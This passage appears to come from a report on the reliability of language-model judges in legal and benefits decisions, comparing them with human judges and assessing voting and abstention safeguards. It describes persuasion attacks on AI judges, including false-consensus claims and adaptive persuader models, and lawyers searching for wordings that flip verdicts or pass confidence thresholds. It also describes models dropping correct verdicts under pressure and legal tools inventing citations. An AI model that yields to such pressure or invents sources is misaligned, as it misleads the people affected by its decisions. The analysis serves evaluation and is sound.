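Each model was more likely to change its answer after an edit on posts where its answers also varied across repeated runs. The abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between a model's uncertainty about a post and how often its answer flipped, but the results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. The paper doesn't explain the higher range, and I would rely on the lower one because its method is sound. The researchers ran 200 posts 15 times each, measured uncertainty on 14 of the runs, and counted flips against the remaining one, so that an unusual answer in one run couldn't inflate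 both measures.

Correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 mean that uncertainty accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates. The researchers estimate that a model's answer flips 35% to 55% of the time on a post where its repeated runs split about 10 to 5, compared with 15% to 25% on a post where they are nearly unanimous. Repeated runs can help an agency find fragile claims, but a claim can still flip when the runs agree.

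The persuasive lines also show why searching is more effective than guessing. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the editing model replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. An advocate might add that line and harm her client if she can't see the model's answers, but if she can, she will drop the draft and try another.

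### Trivial changes and sustained pressure

Researchers at Meta compared the effects of trivial changes and determined persuasion in *Jagged Judges* (2026). They had nine models grade texts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether an AI system's reply was safe or whether a person or a machine had written a passage. Half the tasks called for one of two verdicts. The other half called for a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers generally counted a change of two or more points as a flip.

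The trivial changes were running the same text ten times, adding a random string that the model was told to ignore, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Across the nine models, the average rate of changed verdicts in these tests ranged from 2% to 9%. The paper describes the repeat-run figures both as a share of runs and as the share of items with any change in ten runs, so the exact rates are hard to compare with those from other studies.

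The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The scripted challenges were "are you sure", a counterargument, the opinion of a supposed expert, and a false report that three independent reviewers had disagreed with the verdict. In the hardest test, another model read the conversation so far and wrote a new argument at each turn.

According to the abstract, verdicts flipped 25% to 71% of the time under static pushback and 62% to 91% of the time with the adaptive persuader. These ranges run from the most stable task to the least stable, averaged over all nine models, though the wording suggests a range across models. The 25% to 71% range covers only the false consensus on two-verdict tasks. Repeated counterarguments changed as few as 2% of scores on one of the other tasks.

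The 62% to 91% range counts an item as flipped if any of three persuader models changed the verdict. A single persuader changed about half of the verdicts, while at least one of the three succeeded on about 73% of items on average. If all items were equally easy to flip and the three attempts were independent, the combined figure would be about 87%. The actual figure is lower because, as in the two-model example but to a lesser degree, some combinations of model and item flip under every persuader and others flip under none.

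For most of the tasks, the researchers chose items likely to cause trouble. To check how much this mattered, they repeated one safety task with 100 items drawn at random. Scripted pressure flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts on the random items, compared with 18% to 29% on the difficult ones. The adaptive persuaders did about as well on both, overturning 70.3% of verdicts on the random items and 69.7% on the difficult ones. Their success on the random items differs from what Kindermans and Staats found when they kept a search realistic, perhaps because the persuaders could add any argument they liked and weren't limited to rewording.

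That freedom also means that some of the changed verdicts may not be faults. But on the tasks with known answers, 70% of the changes under adaptive pressure went from a right verdict to a wrong one or moved away from the correct score, so on balance the persuaders made the models less accurate. This doesn't show that persuasion works better against correct verdicts, because if a judge starts out right on 70% of items, 70% of random reversals will also be for the worse.

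Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts after trivial changes, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest. In the paper's detailed results, the rank correlation between the two rates across the nine models is about −0.8, so models less affected by trivial changes tended to be easier to persuade.

Much of that pattern comes from the models' settings. The three models that reasoned step by step before answering, two from Google's Gemini family and one version of Grok 4.1, had the three highest flip rates under trivial changes and the three lowest under pressure. Among the other six models, the correlation between the two rates is only about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. These results give an agency no reason to assume that a repeatable model will resist pressure, but they also don't show that repeatability makes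 a model easier to persuade.

The results differ for individual items. The researchers tested three predictors of which items would flip under pressure. The size of the majority among the nine models' first verdicts predicted this best, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for agreement between repeated runs and 0.37 for stability when the arguments changed places. Items on which the models disagreed from the start were the most likely to flip.

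Human disagreement also predicted which verdicts would flip, but less strongly. On the two-verdict version of one safety task, the false consensus flipped 37% of verdicts on items that had divided the human annotators and 27% on items where all three had agreed. A model's verdict can therefore be easy to flip even when people agree on the answer.

The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well other models' disagreement predicts flips in a single model, because the researchers appear to have averaged each item's flips over all nine models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared models in pairs and found that instability in one was only weakly related to instability in the other. The items that flipped also varied with the kind of pressure. Those that flipped under mild doubt overlapped only partly with those that flipped under the false consensus (a correlation of 0.36), and flips by the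 adaptive persuaders had correlations of 0.33 to 0.40 with flips under the other challenges. An agency that tests a model with a fixed script will miss many of the claims that an adaptive opponent could flip.

### Whether consistent models are more accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) offers some evidence that more consistent models are also more accurate. It compares forecasting systems on logical consistency and on accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Some consistency checks correlated strongly with accuracy across the systems, and combining several checks seemed to strengthen the correlation.

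Two checks on conditional probabilities did especially well. The simpler one tests whether the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability that both happen. A system that answers 50% to every question fails this check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. But it passes every test that repeats or rewords a question, and the test that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100%.

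This may explain why the forecasting result looks more encouraging than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's result on court cases, where Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o but agreed with the judges no more often. Passing a test is weak evidence of accuracy if a model can pass by always giving the same answer. To detect a model that outputs "refuse" for every benefits claim, an agency could add pairs that should receive different decisions, such as the same file with and without proof that the employer had cut the worker's hours.

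The correlation is across whole forecasting systems, so it doesn't show that any particular consistent answer is correct. The Brier score also depends on when a model's training data ends, because newer data may contain more information about the events in question. And a vendor who trained a model specifically to pass the checks could make it more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Why cases and models show different patterns

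Instability in repeated runs gives some warning of flips under pressure for individual cases, but not for whole models. Both findings make sense if a decision flips whenever something pushes the model by more than the leading answer's margin.

Suppose ten claims have margins of 1 through 10. On Model A, rewording a claim can shift the balance by up to 1.5, which flips one claim, and a determined objection can shift it by up to 6.5, which flips six. On Model B, either change can shift the balance by up to 3.5, which flips three claims. Within each model, the claims that flip when reworded also flip under objection because they have the smallest margins. But Model A is more stable than Model B under rewording and less stable under objection.

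The ordinary failure rate is a better predictor of the rate under search for images because noise and an attacker both change the same pixel values, and the formula converts one effect into the other. We have no such conversion between the effect of a stray space on a language model and the effect of a lawyer's argument. The size of each effect depends on how the developer trained the model and how the agency runs it. GPT-4.1, for example, was the most repeatable of the four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested and the least affected by changes of viewpoint, but it changed its answer most often when the instructions moved.

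An agency that has already chosen a model can use repeated runs to decide which claims a person should check first. To choose between models, it has to test each one with the kind of search it expects the parties to run. If employers' lawyers contest many of its claims, it should prefer Model B, even though Model A would do better on a test that only rewords the files.

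## How human judges vary, and how legal AI tools have erred in use

If an agency rejects a model because its answers flip, a person has to decide the warehouse worker's case instead, and people also decide identical files differently. Researchers have measured this variation in judges since the 1970s, mostly by giving many judges the same case.

### Different judges, the same case

Austin and Williams (1977), in *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases*, gave 47 district court judges in Virginia five short descriptions of minor crimes. Each description included the charge, the testimony and the defendant's record and background. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

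In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) gave 208 federal judges 16 hypothetical cases to sentence. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three of them. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) used these results in their book *Noise* to ask where the disagreement came from. The average sentence was seven years, and sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Part of that spread arose because some judges were harsher than others across the board. The rest arose because judges ranked the cases differently, so that a judge who was lenient on most crimes might be severe on fraud. Each part had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and the squares add up:

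3.4² ≈ 2.4² + 2.4²

If every judge had adopted the same average severity, the spread would have fallen only from 3.4 years to 2.4.

These studies predate the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, so their figures don't describe American sentencing today. Judges may also take less care with a hypothetical case than with a real one. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) avoided that problem by examining real asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 US immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

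Each application went to only one of those judges, so in principle the difference could come from the applications themselves. But if the court assigned applications more or less at random, the two judges received similar mixes on average. Had both judges decided the same applications, they would then have disagreed on at least 83% of them, even if the lenient judge had accepted everyone the strict judge did. Most pairs of judges would disagree far less often than this extreme pair.

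### The same judge on another occasion

None of these studies shows how often a judge would decide the same case differently a second time. In Clancy and colleagues' study, each judge saw each case only once, so the measured differences in how judges rank cases also include any day-to-day variation in each judge's own decisions.

The best-known evidence on how much an individual judge's decisions vary comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people have taken this as proof that judges refuse parole when they are hungry or tired.

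Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* that the order of the cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016) added in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* that favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce some of the same decline.

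The parole data therefore give only weak evidence about hunger, and even a perfect version of the study would have compared different prisoners at different times. The human equivalent of submitting identical text to a model twice is showing an expert the same material again after the expert has had time to forget it. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated about 89% of their match decisions and 90% of their non-match decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

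It would be hard to do the same with judges, who write reasons and remember their cases. Comparing a model's run-to-run instability with the disagreement between two judges therefore favours the model, since the spread between judges is closer to the spread between different models. But a claimant gets one decision from one official, and it matters little to her whether she lost because of who decided her case or the day it was decided.

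### Models and judges on the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy didn't. Law students had responded in the same way, but the federal judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, and none worked.

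The comparison includes only 31 judges, so about 15 or 16 saw each kind of precedent. A gap of less than about 35 percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be chance, so the judges may have followed precedent to a moderate degree without the experiment detecting it. The results for the judges and for GPT-4o also measure different things, because the judges are separate decision-makers, while repeated runs of GPT-4o show only how one decision-maker behaves. Both sets of results concern a single appeal.

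There is a good case that the model handled sympathy for the defendant better than the judges did. Spamann and Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, found that the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's characteristics, which suggests that the judges wouldn't have defended being influenced by them.

Precedent is different because judges must decide whether to follow an earlier decision, which can be wrong, outdated, or based on facts that differ in some important way. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose a weak precedent. Their experiment measured whether it affected the decision, but could not show whether it should have. An advocate can also more easily use a badly chosen or invented precedent to mislead a decision-maker who gives great weight to any precedent in the file.

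Posner and Saran's later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case that came closer to having a correct answer. They asked GPT-5 to decide which of two states' laws applied to a dispute over a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, compared with 52% of the 61 federal judges in the original experiment. However, some of the judges had to apply a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, and a judge who departs from the expected answer under such a standard may be using discretion that the law allows.

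In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran argue that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to reproduce all of it, and they don't recommend replacing judges. Posner took a similar view in a later lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

When a contract doesn't cover some event, a court may have to supply the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created a version of this task with known answers. They took real contracts, removed a term the parties had negotiated, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked people and models to predict what the contract had said. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59%, and the models reached 88%.

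Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models were just producing standard terms without using the rest of the contract. When they rewrote other parts of the deals, the predictions shifted in the direction that the new wording implied. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than any of the human groups.

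This is stronger evidence of skill than the war-crimes appeal, because the parties signed one particular term. It supports using a model to predict what two companies would have agreed. It is much weaker evidence that a model can judge whether the warehouse worker had good cause to resign, because that question has no recorded answer to test the model against.

### Commercial research tools

Most lawyers who use AI ask it to find and summarise law, and the answers can contain hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Dahl and colleagues (2024) in which general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Vendors of legal AI products said they had largely solved the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds. One Thomson Reuters executive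 said this had cut hallucinations to nearly zero.

Magesh and colleagues tested that claim on the 2024 versions of three products. They wrote more than 200 queries, registered their plan in advance, and checked every response by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
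|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 17% | over 60% |

A response counted as incomplete if it didn't answer the question or gave no sources. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the middle column largely because it answered so few questions. Among complete responses, it hallucinated over 40% of the time, about as often as Westlaw's product and twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

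Few of these errors would have been obvious to a hurried reader. Westlaw's product described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI applied a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Searching a database doesn't prevent a tool from relying on overruled law, because the old case is real and its text closely matches the question. Searching for similar wording doesn't establish which court's rule applies in a given place and year.

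Magesh and colleagues chose their queries partly to expose weaknesses, and some contained a false premise for the product to correct. These were not ordinary inputs, so the products' error rate in everyday legal work could be quite different. The vendors have also changed the products since the study, but people still quote its figures as current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 17% to 33% in the present tense.

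Newer evidence is more favourable but covers different tools. In a legal research test that the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2025, three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, that put older test prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. The newest rarely or never cited academic sources that don't exist. This is encouraging about invented legal cases too, but the same test wouldn't detect a real case described wrongly.

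### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data analyst who teaches in Paris, keeps the most widely used record of invented citations in court. It grew from nearly 250 cases in August 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and leaves out fake citations that no court connected with AI. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

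Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it listed 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885, lawyers for 587, and a few cases fell in neither group. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The database doesn't name the tool in 466 of the 587. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the rest, but products sold to lawyers appear too. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel.

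Charlotin's quarterly count has recently started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The total grew by 150 between 12 October and 23 November, but Robert gives only 117 cases for the fourth quarter by 23 November, so some of the additions apparently belong to earlier quarters.

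Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The barrister Matthew Lee, who keeps a British list, disagrees about how serious the problem is. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls that in February 2025 he knew of only two or three British cases and expected the technology to have solved the problem by now. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents. About 64% of its entries involve people without lawyers and 18% involve lawyers, but he warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors.

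### Rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI, after the parties' lawyers pointed out errors in them.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. On 20 July the court published an early draft that had skipped the usual checks, and replaced it three days later. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of the company's account, the opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions, and misstated the outcomes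 of some cited cases.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the errors included misquoted state law and mentions of people who had no part in the case. Both judges responded with extra layers of review. Wingate's staff now also print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reported that Neals issued a corrected opinion in August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Wingate described his order's mistakes as failures to check information, not errors in legal reasoning or in the outcome. Each judge's second ruling is weak evidence of what he would have decided with an accurate draft from the start, because he had already publicly committed himself to a result. The false material may still have made no difference in either case.

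### What these records leave out

Suppose courts discover 400 filings with invented citations in a quarter. That number is the product of how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, the share of those that contain an invented citation, and the share of those errors that someone notices. Four million AI-assisted filings would lead to 400 discoveries if 0.1% contained an invented citation and someone noticed one in ten of those. So would 80,000 filings if 1% contained one and someone noticed half. The error rates differ by a factor of ten, and a database of discovered cases can't show which is closer to the truth.

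The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. The fall from 462 to 376 cases could mean that models invent fewer citations, that more lawyers check them before filing, or that judges have stopped remarking on them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of such incidents anecdotally but didn't systematically track them nationally.

Some kinds of error are also easier to discover than others. Anyone with a legal database can confirm in a minute that a case doesn't exist. It takes longer to notice that a real case doesn't support the point it's cited for, and longer still to notice that the model left out the best case for the other side. The records therefore contain mainly the errors that are easiest to prove.

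The recorded errors reveal almost nothing about inconsistency. Wingate's clerk presumably produced one draft, and nobody knows what a second request would have returned. Only someone who runs the same file twice can see a flip, and people usually stop when they have an answer. A flip also doesn't have to involve a false statement, as the opposing but sound analyses in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study showed. If a judge had relied on one of those analyses, Charlotin would have had nothing to record.

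### One error across many cases

Two systems can make the same number of errors on average but carry very different risks. Suppose the benefits agency employs 40 caseworkers who decide 500 claims each, and an awkward rule about reduced hours matters in 1,000 of the 20,000 claims, or 25 per caseworker. If each caseworker independently has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, we expect four to misread it and make 100 wrong decisions in total. The chance that more than ten misread it, making more than 250 wrong decisions, is about one in 700.

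Now suppose a single model decides all the claims and has the same 10% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that the model gets none wrong and a 10% chance that it gets all 1,000 wrong.

A model's errors can also be harder to detect than caseworkers' errors. When four caseworkers misread a rule, claimants in the same position get different decisions, and an advice centre that handles several of their cases may notice. When the model misapplies the rule, those claimants all get the same refusal, which looks like agency policy. A consistency test won't reveal the mistake either, so someone has to compare the decisions with the law.

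Appeals can reveal these errors, and they are more likely to reveal one that the model repeats across many claims. If 5% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, the caseworkers' errors produce about five appeals and the model's produce 50, all on the same point. A tribunal is more likely to notice a pattern in 50 appeals than in five. Once it does, the agency can correct one system and reopen every affected claim, provided it kept records of which claims depended on the rule.

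From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. MiDAS was conventional software, not a language model, but it applied the same faulty logic to everyone. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

Sensitivity to wording can also cause the same error in many claims. Caseworkers may react differently to the same phrase, but a phrase that makes the model more likely to refuse a claim can have that effect in every claim where it appears.

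Models bought from several vendors might still make many of the same errors. Arbel and Hoffman report that differently trained models, with different prompts, kept giving the same answer about the missing contract terms. Much of that agreement is unsurprising, since models that are each right 88% of the time will usually agree. But nearly all of their errors must have fallen on the unusual deals, where models with similar predictions of what a normal deal contains would tend to make the same mistake. If benefits decisions work the same way, one model could wrongly reject a claim from someone with unusual circumstances, and a second model reviewing the claim could repeat the mistake.

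## Voting, abstention and human review as safeguards

Majority voting reduces run-to-run instability. Suppose the model answers "grant" on 70% of runs of the warehouse worker's file. Two single runs then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the agency runs the file 21 times and takes the majority answer, it gets "grant" about 97% of the time, and two such majority answers disagree about 5% of the time.

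Voting helps least on the closest files. If the model answers "grant" on 55% of runs, two 21-run votes still disagree about 44% of the time, and the agency would need about 370 runs per vote to bring that down to 5%. Yagubyan measured how many runs a vote needs by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs on each question. On average, 3 runs were enough to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time, and 11 runs were enough for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs fell short of 95%.

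Yagubyan counts verdicts outside the majority as incorrect, but the majority verdict is only the model's most common answer and can be wrong. If the worker doesn't deserve the benefit, a single run wrongly grants it 70% of the time and a vote does so 97% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. That share can be higher than the accuracy of single runs. If the model is right on 70% of runs for 80 claims in 100, and on 30% of runs for the other 20, voting raises average accuracy from 62% to 78%. But it cuts the chance of a correct decision on those 20 claims from 30% to under 3%.

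The majority result also doesn't show how close the vote was, because splits of 11 to 10 and 21 to 0 both produce "grant". The agency can avoid this by recording the split. Yagubyan recommends marking a question as uncertain if more than 20% of runs go against the majority, which would usually flag the worker's file.

### Voting over wordings and over models

Running one text 21 times doesn't show how the model would answer a different wording. When Yagubyan tried two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 runs of each, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests. Some of these may have been near ties that could have changed if the same instructions were run again.

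The agency could use a different wording of the file for each of its 21 runs. If 70% of possible wordings always lead to "grant" and the rest always to "refuse", repeated runs of one wording would be unanimous, while a majority vote over 21 random wordings would give "grant" about 97% of the time. Rewording also makes it less useful for a lawyer to search for a favourable phrase, because the agency replaces the phrase before the model sees it. She keeps any advantage from her choice of arguments, and if she can copy the agency's whole procedure, she can test her submissions against it. Someone also has to check that the rewordings preserve the facts.

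Voting over different models is supposed to catch the errors that one model repeats. It works only to the extent that the models fail on different questions. If N votes have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth fewer independent votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that error correlations on maths and science questions averaged 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. At 0.68, 21 runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and adding more runs can never raise that above 1.5. Four models at 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.7. On 30 hard competition problems, a vote of four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for 32 runs of a single model. Part of that gap may come from stronger models on the panel, because the gain was only 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points when Liu matched the models'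 accuracy.

The best evidence from law is less favourable to voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the researchers conclude that voting doesn't help.

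That conclusion seems too strong. The average model scored about 75% and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so an agency that didn't know which model was best would probably have gained from voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure doesn't support the researchers' view that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

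Panels face an extra difficulty with yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a benefits claim, because all the models that are wrong give the same answer. With a maths problem, the wrong answers can differ from each other, which leaves the right answer with the most votes. If four models were each right on 90% of claims and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on one claim in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.47, Liu's formula gives about 270 in 10,000. Choosing more accurate models may help less than expected, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

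Such a panel is more useful for deciding which claims need human review. In this example, all four models agree on about 83% of claims, and about 3% of those shared answers are wrong, compared with 10% of a single model's answers.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

With abstention, the system answers only when a measure of confidence is above a threshold, and passes the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses labelled cases to set the threshold so that the error rate stays below a target with a stated probability.

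Here is how the benefits agency could use their method. It takes 1,000 past claims whose correct decisions it knows, runs each one 21 times, and uses the number of runs that agree as its measure of confidence. It wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of the answers it uses are wrong. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step:

| Runs that must agree | Claims answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
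|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 19 or more | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 17 or more | 650 | 24 | 3.7% | 5.2% |

The agency stops at 19, so the model decides half the claims. At 17, the observed error rate still looks acceptable, but the upper bound is above 5%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on predicting which of two texts people would prefer. Using 500 labelled pairs of summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system answered 55.7% of pairs on average and met the target in 90.8% of splits, in line with their chosen confidence level of 90%. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, it answered 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of splits.

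Without the upper bound, the researchers chose the most lenient threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement with people on the summaries was below 10%. Coverage was similar, at 57.7%, but the system met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

Coverage depends on how well the confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. A model's own stated confidence is a poor measure. In one of Jung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's stated confidence ranked a randomly chosen right verdict above a wrong one only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their own measure reached 72%. They prompted the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measured how far the answers agreed.

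Even a perfect measure has to decline some cases. If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share it must decline, which for simple right-or-wrong answers is:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong 24% of the time has to decline at least 15.6% of cases to reach an error rate of 10% on the cases it answers. That minimum assumes it declines only cases it would have got wrong, so real systems usually decline many more.

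### What the guarantee covers

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes conformal risk control, which limits the expected error, from COIN, a later method that uses an upper confidence bound, as Jung and colleagues do. A limit on the expected error holds on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, so an agency's error could exceed it if its set is unlucky.

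Basic conformal prediction is easier to misread. It outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a benefits claim, the set could be "grant", "refuse" or both. An agency might act on the single answers and review the rest. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 60 get both answers and 40 get a single answer, and five of those single answers are wrong. The sets contain the right answer for 95% of the claims, but 12.5% of the single answers are wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between a guarantee about the set and one about the accepted answers.

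*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) shows this gap in 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Saka works for the legal AI company JudicialMind. When basic conformal prediction set to 95% gave a single answer, it was right 85.9% of the time. The court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right more often across the full set.

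A stricter version with upper bounds was right 96.8% of the time, but it answered only 14% of cases. These results come from a simple program that counts words, not from a language model. Saka also reports that 96.3% of would-be errors went to human review, but so did 86% of all cases, and choosing that many cases at random would have caught about 86% of the errors.

Accuracy on the rare cases without a violation also fell below the promised level in 46% of random splits. Half of Saka's data contains only about 51 such cases, and even if the system got all 51 right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 5.7%. An agency that refuses few claims would have the same trouble showing that its refusals are reliable.

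### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows how an acceptable average error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose the model answers 1,000 claims and is wrong on 1% of the 900 easy ones and 30% of the 100 hard ones. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, which meets a 5% target. If hard claims double to 200 in 1,000, the overall rate rises to 6.8%, although the model hasn't changed. The agency can set a separate threshold for each type of claim, but it needs enough labelled claims of each type.

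A mild change may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But this was an experimental result, since the mathematical guarantee no longer applied. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability evidence may no longer be valid whenever the model, prompt or workflow changes, and that someone must then retest the affected parts.

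Strategic inputs are a bigger problem. The employer's lawyer can test drafts until she finds one that gets "refuse" 21 times out of 21, which passes even the strictest threshold. If one draft in 100 does this on a claim that deserves the benefit, she will probably find one within 100 tries. If lawyers wrote the labelled claims before they could test their wording on the model, those claims would contain few such drafts.

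Abstention also lets through errors that the model repeats with high confidence. If the model misreads the rule on reduced hours on every run, all the affected claims get unanimous answers. When the rule affects many of the labelled claims, these errors push the upper bound above the target at every threshold, so the agency can at least tell that something is wrong. When the rule affects only five claims in 1,000, the system can get all five wrong and still meet its target. And if the officials who labelled the claims misread the rule in the same way, the agency will count the errors as correct.

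### Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

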